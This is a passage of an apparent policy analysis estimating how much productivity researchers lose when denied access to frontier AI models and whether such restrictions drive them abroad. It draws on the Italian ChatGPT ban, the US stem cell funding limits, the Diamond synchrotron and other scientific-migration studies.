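This makes a frontier model mostly generic capital, with a specialised part that goes out of date fast. Companies release new models every few months, so she would soon have had to redo much of this work anyway. The laboratory disasters offer some evidence that this softens the loss. Among lab heads who lost specialised capital, only those in older laboratories, whose material was probably more out of date, recovered by changing topic.

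The big exception is again a researcher who studies the restricted model itself. Like the scientists who ran out of mice, she can find another project, but it may not be as useful for AI safety.

### ChatGPT in Italy and China in 2023

The most direct evidence about losing an AI model comes from Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in April 2023 over privacy concerns. The model involved is now very old. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared programmers in Italy with programmers in Austria, France and Spain, using the public activity of more than 36,000 people on the code-hosting site GitHub during the four working days before the ban and the four after it.

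The study found no significant effect on overall output. In the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT, less experienced programmers there were about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day, perhaps because they no longer had to fix ChatGPT's faulty code. But Italian programmers as a whole were about a third less likely to close an "issue" (a bug report or to-do item) on any given day.

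Some people quote a far larger loss of 50%. That figure comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an early version with about 8,000 users that has since been replaced. The 50% applied only to releases of finished software in the first two business days, by programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. That version's other measures of output showed no significant change.

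Four days is a short time to judge a tool. *Beyond Code* (2025) covers the same ban over four months, from eight weeks before it to four weeks after it, and reports that productivity fell by 6.4% while ChatGPT was unavailable. That is a plausible size for the period. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) cites another study in which generative AI raised programmers' output by 2.4%, measured by the number of code changes they submitted.

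These effects were small partly because Italian programmers still had alternatives, including GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard, and partly because some Italians got around the restriction and went on using ChatGPT.

Leakage was probably greater in China, where OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) trained a classifier to recognise abstracts polished by ChatGPT, partly from words it often uses, such as "delve", and ran it on scientific preprints. By August 2023 it flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% from countries where ChatGPT was legally available. The Chinese rate reached that level before the first major Chinese chatbot opened to the general public.

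Chinese scientists may simply have had more use for help with English. To check this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. They estimated that use was still about two percentage points higher where OpenAI did not allow ChatGPT. The method detects only polished abstracts, so it would miss an American who used ChatGPT just to write code. Still, it gives no sign that the restriction kept Chinese scientists from using the model.

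Researchers may have used ChatGPT mainly to tidy up the prose in these preprints, and Bao and colleagues found no significant link between using it and getting more citations or a better journal. Today's models run experiments and write whole programs, so losing access would set a researcher back more, although she also has much better substitutes. Restrictions should also be harder to get around when a company gives a model only to a short list of approved organisations than when the model is a free chatbot.

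### The access gap in numbers

How much a researcher loses when a restriction moves her from a frontier model to the best open-weight model depends on the ratio of her output with each. If the frontier model raises her output by 50% and the open-weight model raises it by 40%, she goes from 1.5 times her unaided output to 1.4 times, a loss of 1 − 1.4/1.5, or about 7%. If the gains are 100% and 50%, she loses 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%.

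| Gain from the frontier model | Gain from the best substitute | Loss after switching | Loss with no substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 7% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 200% | 150% | 17% | 67% |

The last row describes the Toronto researcher from earlier. AI helps her more than it helps the researcher in the second row, but she loses less from the restriction because her substitute is closer to the original. The last column shows what each person would lose if AI disappeared altogether.

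Laboratory disasters reduced the affected scientists' publications by 16% on average. A 7% loss is less than half of that, and a 25% loss is well above it. Scientists regained the generic capital destroyed in those disasters after a couple of years, but an access gap lasts until the restriction ends or the substitutes catch up.

Models also help with only part of a scientist's job. Suppose coding takes 40% of her time without AI. The frontier model makes her coding three times as fast, and the open-weight model makes it twice as fast. Work that would take a month without AI then takes 0.6 + 0.4/3 = 0.73 months with the frontier model and 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8 months with the open-weight model. If she has to switch to the open-weight model, her coding is a third slower, but she gets only about 8% less done overall. Large differences between models on coding tests can therefore lead to fairly small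 differences in how much research gets done.

By these numbers, scientists lose very little work during a short restriction. Over the 18 days of the June 2026 restriction, a 7% loss adds up to a little over one day's work and a 25% loss to four and a half days, which is too little to make anyone emigrate. If the June order did change anyone's plans, it was more likely because they feared another one.

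### How far behind the substitutes are

As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best models that American companies sell. At worst, most researchers who lose access to a model would have to use one that is some months behind. A researcher who loses only Anthropic's models can switch to OpenAI's or Google's, and would need an open-weight model only if all the leading companies denied her access.

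Researchers in China, who are in roughly that position, do rely on open-weight models, though perhaps not only because they have to. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that papers from Chinese institutions were about 14 percentage points more likely than others to use Chinese open-weight models, but less than one point more likely to use open-weight models from elsewhere. If these researchers only needed a replacement for American commercial models, they should have turned to foreign open-weight models more often too. Language, familiarity or local support probably plays a part. The study lacks country data for many of the most recent papers, so its findings for the current year are less certain.

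Chinese developers also appear to have reacted to American restrictions by building more on models they can keep. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) counts "forks", copies that developers make of a code project to work on it. After the policy events in the study, the average Chinese language-model project gained about one extra fork every seven weeks, while the average American project gained one every 83 weeks. Making a fork takes a few seconds, so this is weak evidence of serious work. The paper also finds that, after US export controls, Chinese research put relatively more emphasis on compressing models and running them cheaply, a change of topic much like the one the mouse shortage caused.

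There is some reason to think the gap will widen. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. METR estimated that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the estimate.

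If frontier models improve faster, the same lag in months becomes a larger gap in ability. Open-weight models that stay exactly six months behind will trail by 5 points on a test if frontier models gain 10 points a year, and by 10 points if they gain 20. The lag in months will also grow if the developers of open-weight models don't speed up too. They may well do so, since they can also use AI in their research, but METR's estimate covers only Anthropic.

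An outsider is further behind an Anthropic employee than the lag in public models suggests, because the employee can use the company's unreleased models.

However, METR measured how fast models improve, not how much more one person gets done with them, so doubling the gap in ability may not double the access gap. If the frontier and open-weight models both already write all the code a researcher needs, a better frontier model adds little to her output. But if a new frontier model can run a whole experiment overnight and the open-weight model still can't, her loss could go from 7% to 25% with that single release.

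## Whether US limits on stem cell research drove scientists abroad

From August 2001 to March 2009, the US government refused to fund research on most human embryonic stem cells, while Britain, Israel, Singapore and other countries were more permissive. American biologists who wanted to work with the newer cells therefore had a reason to emigrate. This is the closest precedent for the third premise, that researchers who lose access respond by moving. There are fairly good records of where these biologists went.

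### The rule of August 2001

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body. Extracting them destroys the embryo, so many people object to the research. The extracted cells keep dividing, and a laboratory can send batches of the resulting "line" to other scientists.

On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research only on embryonic stem cell lines that already existed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) put their number at more than 60, but in practice only 21 qualified, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research* (2013). HeraldNet reported that Douglas Melton, a Harvard biologist, knew of only one or two that were helpful.

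The rule technically expanded funding, because the government had never funded this research before. But scientists judged it against guidelines from August 2000, which had promised to cover new lines as well, provided that private money had paid for creating them. They had already submitted applications on that basis.

Under the rule, scientists could still create and study new lines with private, state or local money, but they generally had to keep that work out of buildings and off equipment that federal grants had paid for. Arnold Kriegstein, who ran the stem cell institute at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), said that sharing facilities would have meant accounting for every expense, which his institute decided would be "a nightmare" (Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem-cell gold rush*). Many institutions built second laboratories instead.

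Predictions of a brain drain began before the rule took effect. In *Scientists Seek Passports to Freer Environments*, Brickley quoted Harry Griffin of the Roslin Institute, the Scottish laboratory that cloned Dolly the sheep: "I'm sure we are going to see a reverse brain drain." Roger Pedersen, a well-known stem cell scientist, left UCSF for Britain at about the same time, and his move was widely publicized. He blamed political uncertainty, but he had decided to leave before Bush announced any limits.

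### Intentions and job offers

*Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006) reports a survey of American stem cell scientists in autumn 2005 and of biomedical researchers in less contentious fields a few months later. Usable answers came from 365 stem cell scientists, about a third of those contacted, and 1,029 of the other researchers, about a quarter.

Of the stem cell scientists who ran their own laboratories, 34% thought they were likely to leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21% of laboratory heads in the other fields. Of the students and postdoctoral researchers in stem cell research, 21% would have preferred to go to another country if they moved, compared with 7% of those in the other fields. Levine attributed the second difference to the larger number of foreigners in stem cell research, many of whom could return to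 their home countries.

He also asked about job offers in the previous 12 months. California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) reprints the main results. Stem cell lab heads were 1.6 times as likely as other lab heads to have had any offer and 5.3 times as likely to have had one from abroad. An estimated 12% had offers from both inside and outside the United States.

The figure of 5.3 comes from very few people. The survey reached about 210 stem cell lab heads, so 12% of them is about 25. Levine's article cautioned that "too few international offers were reported to draw firm conclusions", as BioEdge's *Are stem cell scientists migrating?* points out.

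A more basic problem with the comparison is that only about 35% of the stem cell scientists had ever worked with human embryonic cells. Most of the others worked with adult or animal cells, which the rule did not restrict, although many expected to use human embryonic cells later. Universities may have been trying to recruit stem cell scientists simply because the field was fashionable.

Levine's best evidence that policy mattered comes from comparing states. Stem cell lab heads in states with restrictive state laws rated their chance of leaving about 1.1 points higher, on a ten-point scale, than their age, tenure and other characteristics would predict. But the federal rule applied in every state, so the comparison is evidence about the laws in states such as Michigan and Pennsylvania, not about the federal rule.

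### Where the scientists went

Scientists put their employer's address on every paper, so a new address shows that they moved. Papers from 1998 to 2008 make it possible to compare American researchers who worked on human embryonic stem cells, those who worked on other stem cells, and life scientists with no connection to stem cells.

Among life scientists who moved to another city between 1998 and 2002, those working on human embryonic stem cells were no more likely than the others to go abroad. The share of them going abroad jumped in 2003, quickly fell back, and after 2005 tended to be lower than among other life scientists. The jump could be chance, because so few of these scientists moved in any one year, though it stands out more when they are compared with other stem cell researchers. If the limits did drive scientists abroad, they affected a small number for about a year.

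The clearer effect was inside the United States. In November 2004, California voters approved Proposition 71, which set aside $3 billion over ten years for stem cell research. The share of moving human embryonic stem cell scientists who chose California rose from 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006, then fell to about 7%, the normal figure for life scientists. Those already working in California became less likely to leave. Moves to California fell while moves abroad were rising, then increased once moves abroad fell, which suggests that some scientists who might have emigrated went to California instead.

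These records compare the destinations of people who moved, so they can't show whether the rule made more people move. They also omit scientists who went elsewhere instead of coming to the United States. They count scientists as working on human embryonic cells only if they published on them, so the affected group leaves out Americans who gave up on the idea early and stayed home. This last omission should make emigration look more common than it was, but the records still show little of it.

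### American research after the rule

A country can lose research even if its researchers stay. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) counted how many later papers from the United States and from elsewhere cited 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells. They did the same for RNA interference, a technique for switching genes off. It was also a 1998 American breakthrough, but the rule did not affect it.

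On this measure, American stem cell research fell 35–40% below the expected level. The shortfall was about 59% in 2002 and 2003 and 29% from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically detectable. The 25 leading universities almost fully recovered after 2003, while other American institutions never quite did. Papers Americans wrote with foreign partners dipped in 2001, but there was no effect after that.

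Output dropped by about half in 2001, probably too early for the rule to explain it, since Bush announced the rule that August and papers take six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election had already discouraged scientists. If they are right, fear of a restriction reduced output nearly as much as the restriction itself.

By contrast, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) counted papers by country and found no significant overall effect of the limits on American research.

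| Share of papers, to 2010 | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with strict rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

American research probably fell behind for two or three years and then caught up, which would explain why the two studies reach different conclusions. In *An international gap in human ES cell research*, Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006) counted only papers in which researchers used or created the cells, and found a significant gap between American and foreign output up to 2004. Vakili and colleagues added up 12 years of papers, most of them from the later years, so low American output in the early years hardly affects their total. They also mention a brief lag in the early 2000s.

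### What scientists did instead of leaving

Many of them began by finding other money. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. UCSF got $16 million from Ray Dolby, the founder of Dolby Labs, and $5 million from Andy Grove of Intel. This private money probably explains why the recovery began in 2004, before any state had awarded a grant, and why leading universities recovered first.

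State money came later but was larger. New Jersey awarded the first state grants in December 2005, and lawsuits held up California's until April 2006. The states provided about $250 million for human embryonic stem cell research in 2007, while the federal government spent $88 million on it in 2008. Output then grew quickly in the states that had started funding the research early and shrank in those that never funded it. California produced 30% of American papers in the field.

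Other scientists worked with partners abroad. Almost 30% of American papers on human embryonic stem cells had a foreign co-author. Vakili and colleagues found that Americans in the field worked with partners in countries with flexible rules 3.9 times as often as with partners in countries with strict ones, compared with 1.5 times as often in the other two fields. American scientists could do their share of the work at home while their partners abroad handled the forbidden cells.

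Some scientists changed topic. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell*, separated research on creating new stem cell lines, which could not get federal money, from research on how the cells develop into other types, which could if it used approved lines. Between 1998–2001 and 2002–2005, the American share of papers on creating lines fell from 25% to 14%, while its share of papers on cell development rose from 25% to 32%. The first result is based on few papers, since Moon and Cho found only 94 on creating lines in 11 years, but both changes are what one would expect if scientists moved to research that could get federal money.

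### Why offers and intentions exceeded moves

Job offers measure employers' demand for scientists more than scientists' willingness to move. A scientist with three offers can accept only one, or she can use all three to negotiate for a better laboratory at her current institution.

Scientists' stated interest in moving is weak evidence that they will move. Levine asked scientists outside New Jersey how interested they would be in working there, with and without a proposed $380 million programme for stem cell research. The share who rated their interest at least seven out of ten was 11% without the programme and 65% with it. Most of the country's stem cell scientists were unlikely to move to New Jersey, and most of those who gave a high score presumably did not expect to.

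Scientists who were serious about moving could do so without leaving the United States. In Levine's survey, 89% of those who used or expected to use human embryonic stem cells put California among their top three states. "Given a choice, most scientists would prefer to stay in the country," Levine told Capitol Weekly. Countries with flexible laws were also less attractive than those laws suggested. Furman and colleagues note that these countries spent far less on the research than the United States did, even under the Bush rule.

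Access to cells was also only one of several considerations. When Levine asked lab heads to choose the most important factor in a move, 37% named the strength of the network of collaborators and 15% named state funding. In later interviews, stem cell professors who had moved between countries, or were about to, ranked career prospects, research funding and personal reasons above a country's stem cell laws. The Bush rule could still have mattered because it was about funding, but these answers suggest that a scientist who could replace the money had little reason to leave.

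### How far the comparison holds for AI models

Frontier models and stem cell lines are both valuable research tools that a scientist may be able to use in one country but not in another. A supplier can share either widely without using it up. By February 2004, researchers had received more than 400 shipments of the approved stem cell lines, according to the US health department's *Fact Sheet*. The supply of lines was also concentrated. Two thirds of the papers that Owen-Smith and McCormick examined used lines from one institute in Wisconsin, and a critic at a US Senate hearing complained that the rule put ten organisations in control of all the eligible cells.

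A laboratory that has received a batch of stem cells can keep growing them, but a company can cut off access to a frontier model even for someone who moved countries to get it. Moving to get access to a model is therefore riskier than moving to get access to a cell line.

AI researchers also have less need to move than stem cell biologists did, because AI models can be used remotely. A biologist had to have the cells in her laboratory or find a partner who did. An AI researcher without access to a model could have a colleague in a permitted country run her experiments the same day, though the company's terms may forbid it.

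Substitutes for a frontier model also arrive within months, much faster than substitutes for embryonic stem cells did. After the Bush rule, five years passed before Shinya Yamanaka's group in Kyoto made adult mouse cells behave like embryonic ones, and another year before his group and an American team did it with human cells. Even then it was unclear whether these cells could fully replace embryonic ones. If the Bush rule moved so few people even though it lasted more than seven years and there was no good substitute for most of that time, a restriction on one company's models should move fewer.

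There are also reasons to expect more movement in AI. The Bush rule gave scientists a reason to leave the country that had the most money and many of the best colleagues. Anthropic's rule against using its models in China and other unsupported regions gives researchers there a reason to leave, and those who move to the United States for the models also get access to American salaries and laboratories. Those salaries are far higher than universities offered stem cell scientists, so AI researchers have more to gain from moving, although the salaries might well attract them without the models.

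The rule also withheld only funding, so Harvard could get round it with donations, but donations can't buy access to a model that a company refuses to supply. The countries with strict rules are a better comparison for restricted AI access because they typically made the research itself illegal. They produced 11% of papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 28% of papers on other stem cells. This gap was much larger and lasted longer than the American one, but nobody seems to have measured whether their scientists emigrated or just worked on something else.

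The stem cell case is least informative about rules based on nationality. The Bush rule applied to both Americans and foreigners, and any of them could avoid it by taking a job in Britain or Singapore. A rule about foreign persons applies only to people who are already citizens of another country, and some of them would find it easier to leave than the average American biologist did. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* (2010) found that China appealed to US-based researchers in every biomedical field, but that its appeal was largely limited to the Chinese diaspora. An American rule that excluded Chinese citizens from frontier models would affect members of the group most willing to consider moving to China.

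## How funding, facilities and colleagues affect where scientists go

When the Bush administration's rule withheld federal money, most stem cell biologists found other funding or partners, and few emigrated. They had to consider their jobs, colleagues and families as well as access to stem cells. AI researchers weigh the same things, so how many would move to get access to a model depends on how much that access matters to them by comparison.

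### Comparing two places

Economists usually describe migration as a comparison between two places. Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, adapted this idea to scientists. In her model, a scientist stays at home if

U(x_h, m_h, γ_h + Y, p_h) > U(x_f, m_f, γ_f + Y − C, p_f)

Here U is how well off she expects to be, h is home and f is the foreign country. The other letters are job features (x), country features (m), expected earnings (γ), other income (Y), the cost of moving (C) and the research she expects to produce (p).

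Frontier models, equipment, grants and good colleagues all matter mainly through their effect on p. C includes leaving family behind and the trouble of getting a visa.

Suppose a place rule excludes Canada. The researcher in Toronto would regain five experiments a month by moving to Boston, and she values them at $10,000 a year. If moving costs her $60,000, the restriction would have to last six years for regained access to the model alone to cover that cost. A job in Boston that paid $50,000 more would cover it in a little over a year, even without the model.

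A restriction could matter to every researcher and still move few of them, because access to the model changes the decision only for people who were already close to moving. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 researchers in Canada, each would lose between zero and $100,000 a year by leaving, with the losses spread evenly across that range. If access to the model is worth $10,000 a year to each of them, about 100 would gain by moving. If it is worth $2,000, about 20 would.

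### A machine that scientists had to visit

If tools attract scientists, a large, immovable machine should attract them most. The Diamond Light Source in Oxfordshire is one such machine. It is a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays for studying molecules and materials. It opened in January 2007 and cost about £380 million.

Helmers and Overman (2013), in *My precious! The location and diffusion of scientific research*, measured Diamond's effect using a political dispute over its location. The British government first planned to build it at Daresbury, near Manchester, next to an older synchrotron. The Wellcome Trust, a charity that paid part of the cost, preferred Oxfordshire and got its way. Because Daresbury was a serious candidate, what happened there is a reasonable guide to what would have happened in Oxfordshire without Diamond.

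After 2007, research in related fields grew sharply within 25 kilometres of Diamond, with no similar growth around Daresbury. In a later summary of the published version of their study for the London School of Economics (LSE), Helmers and Overman put the gain at about 11% more articles from nearby scientists over 2000–2010.

Hardly anyone moved to be near the machine, though. Only 28 scientists, 1.3% of those in the 2013 version, moved to an institution in a different area after Diamond opened. Sixteen ended up closer to it and 12 farther away. Five moved into the 25-kilometre circle and five moved out, leaving no net change.

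The growth came from new scientists instead. Helmers and Overman identified moves from changes of address on papers, so a student who arrived in Oxford and published her first paper there would count as new. Some of these newcomers may otherwise have gone to Manchester or Grenoble, but the records can't show that. Senior jobs near Diamond are also hard to get, so some established scientists may have moved after 2010, when the data end.

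### Whether remote use separates the tool from the place

Most people who use Diamond don't work there. Harwell Campus' *Diamond Light Source* lists more than 14,000 users and about 700 staff. Researchers apply for time on the machine, which is free if they publish their results, and Diamond offers them accommodation. They can also send in samples for its staff to test, but then they have less freedom to adjust the experiment.

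Scientists told Helmers and Overman that without Diamond they would have used a synchrotron abroad, for example in France or Switzerland, or dropped that line of research. They did not describe emigrating as an alternative.

AI models are even easier to use remotely than research facilities, so scientists mostly don't have to move to use them unless rules restrict access by location.

Output also rose among scientists near Diamond who never used it, probably because they learned from nearby scientists who did. The equivalent for a frontier model is contact with the people who trained it. A researcher in Toronto can use the model from home but can't regularly meet its developers in person, and that would be a reason to move even if no restriction existed.

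### Weather forecasting and the first computers

Early computers are a closer analogy for a tool that people cannot use from abroad. In 1950 an American team used ENIAC, a US Army computer, to produce the first computer weather forecasts. *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) describes how other countries tried to catch up.

At Tokyo University, Shigekata Syono's group published papers on the new method that same year. His students had so little funding that many tutored part-time, and the group's computer was a slow electromechanical machine. During the 1950s and early 1960s, almost a dozen of these students emigrated to American universities.

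Yang attributes the departures from Japan to the few jobs at its weather agency, and to the United States' money and generous immigration policy for foreign scientists. Access to computers does not seem to explain the departures, which continued into the early 1960s even though the agency had installed an American IBM 704 in 1959. One student, Kanzaburo Gambo, spent two years at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where the American forecasting effort was based, and then went home to help run the Tokyo group.

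Carl-Gustaf Rossby was among the most prominent meteorologists in America, which had the best computers. After the Second World War he returned to his native Sweden, where the government had created a professorship at Stockholm University. Many of his former colleagues visited him there.

Sweden had hoped to buy American computers, but in 1948 the US State Department signalled that it would tightly control their export. Swedish engineers built their own instead, and their second machine, BESK, drew heavily on a Princeton design. In 1954 Sweden became the first country to use computer weather forecasts operationally, a year before the United States. When the United States relaxed its export controls in the 1960s, competition from IBM helped to destroy the Swedish computer industry.

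Yang's account covers too few people to show how often scientists move for access to computers. In its two best-documented cases, though, the Japanese students went where they could find jobs, and Rossby moved away from the most advanced computers. When the United States restricted Sweden's access, Sweden built a substitute and scientists did not leave in large numbers.

### Soviet scientists and the $500 grants

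When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, government funding for research nearly ended, laboratories ran short of supplies and some scientists earned as little as $7 a month. Scientists lost much more than a tool, and they were also freer to leave. Close to 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers moved to the United States in the 1990s, according to Ganguli (2014). *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*, Ganguli's study of the records of more than 15,000 Russian scientists, found that those who emigrated were younger, more productive and more likely to be men than those who stayed.

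In 1993 the financier George Soros offered $500, about a year's salary, to any scientist who had published at least three papers in approved journals since 1988. More than 26,000 people received it. Ganguli's 2011 study compares scientists who only just qualified, because the earliest of their three papers appeared in 1988, with scientists who only just missed out, because theirs appeared in 1987. The two groups were very similar before the grants, so the money is the likely reason for later differences. In her data, only 26% of the first group received a grant, and 11% of the second group also did, so she scaled up the differences between the groups to estimate the effect of receiving one.

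A grant more than doubled a scientist's publications over the next four years. It also raised the chance that she was still publishing between 1998 and 2002 by about 41 percentage points, from a base of 50%.

The grant's effect on emigration is much less certain. The estimated reduction was a statistically insignificant 12 percentage points over the whole sample and 32 points in Moscow, with no clear effect outside Moscow. The Moscow figure is hard to believe, because only about 10% of the scientists who just missed the grant and kept publishing ever listed a foreign address. The abstract of the final article, *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017), reports the effects on publishing and on staying in science but does not mention emigration.

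Research grants can increase emigration as well as reduce it. Soros also gave $1,000 to the research teams of the most highly rated applicants, and this grant seems to have raised emigration among the team leaders by 5.7 points. Ganguli suggests that it kept them productive until they could find a position abroad.

These scientists had lost most of their pay and much of their equipment, yet only about 10% of those who kept publishing ever listed a foreign address. For AI, that figure is more useful than any of the estimated effects. Giving up research was far more common than moving abroad, as half of the group published nothing between 1998 and 2002. A researcher who loses 7% or even 25% of her output to an access gap has much less reason to emigrate than these scientists did.

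The comparison may understate how mobile AI researchers are. The scientists near Ganguli's cutoff had modest publication records and had been publishing for about 17 years on average, while the Russians who left were younger and more productive.

### Departures after the American cuts

American scientists whose grants the Trump administration cut or delayed in 2025 and 2026 had better options than the Russians did. The Association of American Universities (AAU) cites a March 2025 poll by the journal *Nature* in which more than 75% of about 1,600 researchers were considering leaving the country. Scientists in the United States also sent 32% more applications for jobs abroad in the first three months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024.

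Records of people who actually left are scarcer, and the numbers are smaller. In a survey of 1,000 researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 13% said that their laboratories had lost people to other countries because of the funding changes, according to ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank. The 13% includes laboratories that lost just one person. If every laboratory had ten researchers and each affected laboratory lost one, 1.3% of the researchers would have left.

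The American Institute of Physics has the best figures on actual moves because it records where new physics PhDs go. The class of 2025 left the United States at the highest rate in 30 years, according to Fortune's *‘I don’t think here is our home anymore’* (2026). Among graduates who weren't US citizens, the share leaving rose by more than in any earlier year. The institute didn't ask graduates why they left, and immigration policy had changed along with research funding, so the figures can't separate the effects of the two.

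People in this group had to choose their next job anyway, so, like the new scientists around Diamond, they could respond to a change in conditions without giving up a post.

In 2025, 10,109 people with doctorates in science, technology or health left jobs in the US federal government, about 14% of all such staff. This total doesn't show how many went abroad, since some may have retired or joined an American university. Genetic Literacy Project's *10,000 scientists gone* (2026) nonetheless presents it as a brain drain.

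Scientists who emigrated often had several reasons. Halley Froehlich, a marine scientist, moved from California to Finland after her colleagues' grants were delayed or cancelled, but she was already worried about gun violence and school safety. A neuroscientist who took a job in Britain told WLRN (2026), a Florida public radio station, that new sources of funding were "a big part of this draw". France's national research agency has been offering foreign recruits stable positions and generous funding, according to Scientific American's *Dozens of countries are trying to lure U.S. scientists abroad*.

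An Associated Press report carried by Fortune in October 2026 concluded that nobody could quantify the overall change. More than a year of severe disruption had led some people to leave, and this was mostly visible among those early in their careers, but far fewer had left than the 75% who had considered it.

### What comes before a move

Most studies of scientists' moves include little information about the scientists' private lives. For *The mobility of elite life scientists*, Azoulay, Ganguli and Graff Zivin (2017) assembled the career histories of 10,051 leading life scientists in the United States and looked up when the scientists' children were born.

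Scientists were more likely to move if they published a lot or had strong peers at distant institutions. Strong peers nearby and recent NIH funding made a move less likely. Ganguli suggests in *Why do scientists move and why should we care?* that NIH funding has this effect because transferring a federal grant between institutions is a nuisance.

Scientists rarely moved while their children were between 14 and 17, and mothers were even more reluctant than fathers. Moves became more common just before the oldest child started high school and again after the youngest finished. Moves of less than 50 miles, which rarely require a new school, showed no such pattern.

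All of this evidence is from moves within one country, where nobody needed a visa or had to learn a language. Families probably hold people back more when the move is international. But a 25-year-old about to finish a doctorate has no teenage children and no large grant to transfer, so the evidence applies less to her than to her supervisor.

Many young scientists move abroad even when no restriction pushes them to. Siraj, Harikrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers*, reconstructed the careers of more than 97,000 people who began publishing in India. Of these, 27.8% later moved to the United States, the European Union or another high-income country at least once, and the median first departure came seven years after the first paper. The study includes only people with at least ten papers, so it leaves out many who gave up research early.

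Researchers move between countries steadily, which makes a small effect of access restrictions hard to detect. If a restriction changed the destination of one in 20 of the Indian researchers who left, the share who left would still be 27.8%. A restriction is most likely to change where someone goes during the few months when they are already choosing a job.

### What scientists and AI researchers say they want

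Surveys can cover preferences that have not yet led to a move. The best known is GlobSci, which polled scientists in 16 countries in 2011. *Multiscale impact of researcher mobility* cites what appears to be the same survey, of more than 15,000 scientists, in which the two most important reasons for moving abroad were better career prospects and the prestige of the institution.

AI researchers gave similar answers in 2019, when Remco Zwetsloot and colleagues surveyed about 500 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Their most common reason for preferring a country was its professional opportunities, followed by its lifestyle and culture. Professional opportunities could include access to better models or more computing power, but the term seems to refer mainly to good jobs.

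CSET asked more directly about resources in *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023), a survey of more than 400 AI researchers. More felt held back by a shortage of skilled people than of computing power, and more would have spent extra money on hiring. This is some evidence that colleagues matter more than tools, even in a field that depends on expensive hardware.

These AI surveys are dated because researchers answered them before frontier models could write most of their code. A model that does a junior colleague's work makes it harder to separate the effect of tools from the effect of colleagues. No newer survey seems to cover whether AI researchers would move for access to a model.

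The best argument for taking tools seriously as a factor in where scientists work comes from a broader survey by the networking site ResearchGate, which asked 10,000 researchers what they looked for in a job. Scientific American's *Scientists on the Move* reports that the top answer was the chance to work in an area of particular interest, followed by the chance to develop or contribute to new methods. Salary was a key consideration for only 21%. Researchers who study a restricted model itself would lose the chance to work in their area of interest if they lost access to it.

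However, 70% of the people in that survey were also open to working abroad, and they ranked ease of getting a visa near the bottom. Both answers probably reflect how people picture an ideal job more than what they would do if offered one.

### Where access to a tool ranks

No study has measured all these factors on one scale, so any ranking is a judgement. For a typical researcher considering a move abroad, the evidence supports roughly this order.

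1. A secure job with money for research. The Soviet collapse, the American cuts and the Japanese meteorologists all point to this, and career prospects lead the surveys.
2. Colleagues. Strong peers elsewhere attract elite scientists and strong peers nearby keep them where they are. Around Diamond, even people who never used the machine seem to have benefited from neighbours who did.
3. Family. It seldom determines which country a scientist prefers, but it can delay a move for years or prevent it.
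4. Salary, once it is enough to live on. This could belong higher for AI researchers, because companies pay them so much more than universities do.
5. Access to a particular tool. Scientists visited Diamond, sent it samples or used another synchrotron, and Sweden built its own computer.

Legal status doesn't fit into the list. A person who can't get a visa can't move, however attractive the job is.

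Access to a model matters more to two groups. For people who study the restricted model itself, it may be the most important factor. For students and others already choosing between offers, it could decide between two otherwise similar jobs, since they have to pay most of the costs of moving whichever they take.

Either effect will be hard to see in records of where people go, because the companies with the best models also offer high salaries, secure funding and some of the strongest colleagues in the field.

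## What AI firms and researchers did when access changed

Since 2023, several AI companies have moved staff out of China, or offered to, while the United States was restricting chips, investment and models. These cases provide evidence from AI itself on the third premise, that people who lose access respond by moving. They don't test it cleanly, because companies usually decided who would move and several restrictions changed at about the same time.

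### Microsoft's offer to its staff in China

In May 2024 Microsoft asked about 700 to 800 employees in China to consider transferring to countries such as the United States, Ireland and Australia. Most were engineers of Chinese nationality, according to Semafor's *Microsoft’s offer to relocate China workers could hit Beijing’s AI ambitions*. That was roughly 8% of Microsoft's staff in China, based on Dao Insights' figure of 9,000 for 2022. Microsoft said the transfer was optional, according to TechCentral's *Microsoft asks China AI staff to move to other countries* (2024).

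None of these reports gives the number who accepted, so the figure of 700 to 800 measures what Microsoft wanted. The job offers to stem cell scientists similarly measured demand from universities.

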